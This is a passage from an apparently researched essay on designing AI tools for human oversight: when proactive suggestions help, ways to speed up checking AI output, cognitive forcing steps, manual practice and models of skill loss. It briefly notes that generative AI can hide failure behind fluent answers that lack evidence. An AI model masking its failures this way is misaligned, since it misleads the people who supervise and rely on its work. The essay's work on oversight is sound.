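The last proposal deals with interruptions. Simkute and colleagues recommend that tools hold back suggestions while people are concentrating and offer them at natural breaks. Researchers have tested this more directly with generative AI than they have tested most of the other proposals.

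*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen et al., 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers who used an assistant built into a JetBrains code editor. The assistant offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after a commit, when they had finished a piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, after they had rejected an AI edit. They took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for AI help they had asked for.

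The difference in reading time may not come from timing alone. People usually ask for help when they have a problem, and the answer to a hard question takes longer to understand than a note about tidying code. Opening a suggestion also doesn't mean it was useful. The study provides little evidence about help with hard problems, because the suggestions concerned code quality and often didn't change what the program did.

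An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions when an AI programming assistant intervened without being asked. Users engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Interventions generally worked best at the boundary between tasks. The exception was when a programmer completed a block of code, which happened so often that the assistant sent too many messages.

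Someone who has been stuck on difficult work for an hour won't reach a commit, so a tool that waits for that kind of break before offering help will stay silent when they most need it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* cites a two-week study in which 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate, such as after expressing frustration, as in the middle of a task. The comparison is partly circular, since people will accept more help at moments they consider appropriate, but it suggests that frustration could be a useful signal of when to offer help.

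*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) separates the event that makes a tool check whether help is relevant from the conditions for offering it. For example, a writing tool could check at the end of every paragraph but offer help only if the writer had rewritten the paragraph several times.

Simkute and colleagues also suggest warning people shortly before an interruption and marking their place. An agent that needs a decision could wait a few seconds, then save a note such as "You were fixing the second of three failing tests" for the user's return. They cite research on interruptions in general. They report an experiment in which people who were warned resumed their main task faster, but they cite a book review for it. They also cite work by Altmann and Trafton on how a brief delay helps people remember where they were.

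With agents, better timing can conflict with clear allocation. An agent that works for three hours and asks for approval every ten minutes interrupts the user about 18 times, and the user may start approving without reading. If the agent saves its questions for the user's next break, it may interrupt only three or four times, but an early mistake can spread through an hour of later work. Some of Cocoa's users ran the plan one step at a time to prevent this, while others let it run and corrected it afterwards. Users could reduce the conflict by letting the agent make changes that are easy to undo and having it stop for approval only before those that are not.

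## Safeguards that support checking and keep people skilled

Even when a tool divides the work sensibly and interrupts at the right moments, someone still has to judge its output. Machine-checked proofs and AI code reviewers can do some of this checking. Designers can make the remaining checks quicker or add steps that discourage people from skipping them, but people also have to stay good enough at the work to recognise a mistake.

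The invented hard task takes 240 minutes by hand and 260 with AI, including 120 minutes of checking. Cutting the checking time by a sixth would bring the expected total down to 240 minutes, the same as working by hand, and halving it would bring the total down to 200.

These figures assume that the quicker check still catches every failure. If each missed failure adds 20 hours, as in the earlier example, working by hand takes 264 minutes on average, including time lost to the person's own mistakes. A one-hour check saves time only if it misses fewer than about 13% of failures, so it has to be nearly as reliable as the careful two-hour check, which missed 10%.

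### Highlighting the code to look at

Showing people where to look can speed up checking. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python problems, each with AI-written code that contained mistakes. Each programmer solved one problem without highlights, one with highlights on code to which the model had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on code a programmer would probably need to edit.

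Code that a model gives a low probability is often correct. For example, when many variable names would work, each one has a low probability. A model may also give a very high probability to a mistake.

| | No highlights | Improbable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per problem | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Reached the 10-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
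| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |

Programmers were clearly faster with the second kind of highlighting than with the first. The time saved compared with no highlights was only marginally significant, although the 10-minute limit may have hidden some of the saving. The differences in accuracy and mental load could be due to chance.

The better highlights were also close to an answer key. Nine other programmers had already corrected the same code, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four out of six of them had changed. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet, perhaps by learning from records of past edits. The results therefore suggest what very good highlights could do, and even those reduced the time taken by only about 7%.

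Highlights also affect how people treat the parts that aren't highlighted. Programmers left 87% of the unhighlighted code unchanged with the better highlights, compared with 79% of all the code with none. That was mostly sensible here because the highlights were accurate. But *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages in AI-written text, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked passages. The method is weakest on confident errors, where a model repeats the same false claim every time.

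Some programmers also complained that a highlight didn't tell them whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to address this problem for long AI answers. The tool ranks the doubtful passages and gives the reader context for judging each one and options for what to do about it.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

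Explanations have a poor record as a safeguard, because people often accept wrong answers just as readily when the AI explains them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that checking the explanations in earlier experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the tasks. They ran five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

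In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The drawn route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the smaller ones, which people could solve more easily themselves.

The second study replaced the drawing with written directions such as "left, up, right", which are tedious to follow. On medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the drawing. In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

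This safeguard helped most on the hardest tasks, which is the opposite of polarisation. But mazes are ideal for it, because a large maze is hard to solve while a route drawn on it is easy to check. Few explanations of a legal argument or a product strategy could make a mistake so easy to see.

### Checking against the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested such tools more realistically in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

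The table gives results per 100 answers. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report.

| | Minutes of checking | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 76 | 8 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | 55 | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 42 | 18 | 1 |

People who read the explanations were the fastest, but they accepted three times as many wrong answers as those who read the paragraphs. They also rejected hardly any right answers, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The explanations may therefore be better when an error does little harm, and the paragraphs when an error could be serious. Both groups reported a lower workload than people with the full article.

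The test was somewhat unfair to explanations because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. An explanation that gave arguments for and against the answer might mislead fewer people.

The differences between the groups also depended on how difficult the task was. All three groups were about equally accurate on short answers such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanations. This exploratory analysis suggests that the quickest aid is least safe when answers are hardest to check.

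The paragraphs cut checking time by 28%. The same cut in the invented hard task would reduce its expected time from 260 minutes to about 226, slightly less than doing the task by hand. This is a rough guess, because each check in the experiment took less than a minute, while checking the invented task takes two hours.

### What tests can miss

A person can also check AI-written software by running it. A coding tool can write tests along with the program, so the user only has to see whether they pass.

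One coding problem in the highlighting study by Vasconcelos and colleagues shows the limits of this. The program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra zero to every result. Deleting the zero made it pass all the tests, but it still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Eight of the 30 programmers submitted it with that fault. This happened about as often with highlights as without them, but programmers with the better highlights submitted the faulty program sooner.

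Those tests came with the problem, but when the same model writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. If the model wrongly treats part-time staff as ineligible for a bonus, it may write a payroll program that gives them none and a test that confirms this. The user should therefore read the test cases as well as the results. Twenty examples of employees and their expected pay are much quicker to read than the program, and a payroll manager could spot the mistake without knowing how to code.

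### Making people think before they accept

A quick check is no use if people skip it. *Cognitive forcing functions* are steps in an interface that make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the ingredients correctly 75% of the time and based its advice on what it recognised. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

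When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who had gone through a forcing step agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the immediate-advice group. But people who had no AI at all found it 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, the forcing steps made no significant difference to performance, perhaps because they also made people doubt good advice.

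Participants rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex. On average, they also trusted and liked these versions slightly less, though not significantly. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses tools by user ratings may well reject the safer ones.

The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding thinking. In the half who enjoy it more, the forcing steps cut agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the other half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The two falls are similar enough to be only weak evidence of a real difference between the groups, but only the first group got significantly better at the whole task when the AI was wrong.

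A newer trial applied the idea to the plans that AI tools propose before they start work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

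People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with the "what if" group, not with the control group. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, which is another sign that ratings are a poor guide to which safeguards work.

### Critiques beside the answer

A gentler approach is to show a short critique next to each AI suggestion and let people ignore it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tried this with 24 people who used AI to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. Half of them saw critiques. For example, when the AI proposed ranking charities by how specific their applications were, they saw a critique explaining that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

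Participants' comments during the task and in interviews suggested that the critiques made them think more critically. Their shortlists also resembled one another less than those of people who saw no critiques, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The critiques had no significant effect on questionnaires about reflection and trust either. With only 12 people in each group, the study could detect only large effects. It also found that the value of a critique depends on whether the user has the time and expertise to act on it, and both are often scarce on hard tasks.

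### Adding a step to work that is already hard

These safeguards may add effort to the tasks that already demand the most, though the experiments are fairly reassuring. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people with forcing steps found the task no more difficult than people who saw the advice immediately did. Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions did not increase mental load. But participants spent an hour or less on these studies, and someone who answers the same questions every day may stop thinking about them. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in process plants, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

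Whether an extra step is worthwhile depends on how often the AI fails and how much time a missed failure wastes. In the invented hard task, half of the outputs fail and a missed failure wastes 20 hours. A 10-minute step then saves more time than it takes if it helps the person catch just over two more of every 100 failures. In the easy task, only 5% of outputs fail. Suppose a missed failure wastes two hours and a quick check misses 40% of failures. Even a step that caught all the missed failures would save less than 2 minutes per output on average.

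That supports keeping forcing steps for a small share of cases, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. They would use the AI's own uncertainty to help choose the cases, but this will miss errors the AI is confident about. It's easier to choose cases by what is at stake. For example, a firm could require a second look at every payment above £10,000, however confident the AI is.

Employers can also encourage checking without adding a step to the work. In another maze study, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. The workplace equivalent might be to give people credit for the errors they find and time to look for them.

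### Practice without the machine

People who are well rewarded for checking still can't find mistakes they no longer know how to recognise. Shaping Tomorrow's *Competence Debt* (2026) reports randomised trials by Dubey and colleagues with 1,222 participants. People did better while they had AI help, but when they lost it, they did worse and gave up sooner. These effects appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes, mainly among people who had asked for direct answers. That is too short a time to lose an established skill, so participants probably learned less or became less willing to persist. Years of AI use could still erode professional skills, but establishing that would take much longer studies.

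Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The US Navy experiments with manual monitoring support this kind of regular practice. Some operators may welcome it, since Bainbridge knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no managers were present.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when workload is low. An office could likewise schedule work without AI for quiet weeks rather than right before a deadline.

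Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on work is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general problem-solving strategies. For AI-assisted work, a firm could give staff old cases with known answers, including some in which the AI's output was wrong. The firm should label these as exercises, because Bainbridge warned that faking failures in the live system would destroy operators' trust in it.

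She also proposed that automatic systems should "fail obviously". The autopilot on the China Airlines flight hid a loss of engine power, and generative AI can hide failure by giving a fluent answer when it has found no good evidence. A research tool that left the field blank and listed the sources it had searched would be less impressive but much easier to supervise.

The more time a tool saves, the more time it takes to practise without it. With AI, the invented hard task takes 20 minutes longer than by hand, so doing one of the week's five hard tasks unaided saves 20 minutes. If better checking tools reduce the AI-assisted time to 200 minutes, doing that task by hand adds 40 minutes to the week. If a formal checker reduces it to 25 minutes, practice adds more than three and a half hours. Employers therefore have the least incentive to provide practice when workers get the least of it from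 their ordinary work. Bainbridge noticed the same problem and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### When more help lowers output

Lost skill could outweigh the direct benefit of AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker whose output depends on skill, effort and the AI's help. Workers add effort only until more isn't worth the trouble, so they do less when the AI does more. Skill grows with effort and fades over time.

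This example uses invented numbers in a version of the model with two skill levels. Beginners have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 20. Output depends on the sum of skill, effort and AI help. Each unit of that sum up to 10 adds 1 to output, and each unit above 10 adds 0.5. Beginners make just enough effort to reach 10, while experts are already past it and make none. In the long run, the number of experts per beginner is 0.1 plus 0.09 for each unit of effort by beginners.

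| AI help | Beginner's effort | Share of experts | Beginner's output | Expert's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 35% | 10 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 9% | 10 | 20 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 9% | 15 | 25 | 15.9 |

Raising the AI's help from 5 to 10 lowers average output from 12.7 to 10.9. Beginners produce as much as before and experts produce more, but beginners no longer get any practice, so few become experts. At 20, the AI helps enough to make up for the lost skill.

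Aouad and colleagues prove that output can fall like this when skill fades fast enough and depends more strongly on effort than output depends on AI help. In the two-level version of their model, more help always raises output if skill fades slowly. They don't estimate which real occupations meet these conditions. The model also assumes that people ignore the future, but a trainee who wants to become an expert may choose to practise.

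A more reliable AI can cause a similar problem. Suppose people must decide how much work to do before they know whether the AI has failed, and that the burden of their effort equals a fifth of the value it produces. In a simple version of the model, they do all the work themselves when the AI is at most 80% reliable. Above that, they leave everything to the AI, and average output drops from 100% to just over 80% of the maximum. This loss disappears if they can accurately check the AI's output before deciding how much to do.

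Skilled people are better at such checks. They can put in effort when the AI fails, which keeps them in practice, while less skilled people can't tell when their effort is needed. Under some conditions, the workforce then splits into a highly skilled group and a less skilled one. Aouad and colleagues call this split between people, rather than between tasks, "skill polarization".

### Counting review and mixing the work

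Managers are unlikely to protect time for checking or practice if they don't count it as part of the workload. In the invented team of ten programmers, AI left one senior colleague with 30 hours of reviews a week. A firm that counts only finished code will see ten productive programmers and a colleague who writes very little. If it also counted review hours, it could see the overload and divide the reviews among three people, at 10 hours each.

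Firms could also measure how much of each person's day is hard work and leave them some easy tasks as a break. In the hypothetical 40-hour week, AI saves 24 minutes on each easy task. Doing five of the 40 easy tasks without AI would use up 2 of the 16 hours saved and keep the worker in practice.

The support for these measures is indirect. The maze study with cash rewards suggests that people check more carefully when it benefits them, but it didn't test workload measures. On variety, Bainbridge cites a preliminary study of process operators by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), in which those with a richer pattern of activities reported a greater feeling of achievement. Fast-changing processes were associated with more stress and poorer health. These are correlations from control rooms, so they can't show that adding easy tasks to a lawyer's day would make it less tiring. Few people would find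 it restful to fill in a form that AI could complete in seconds, so workers should probably choose which easy tasks to keep.
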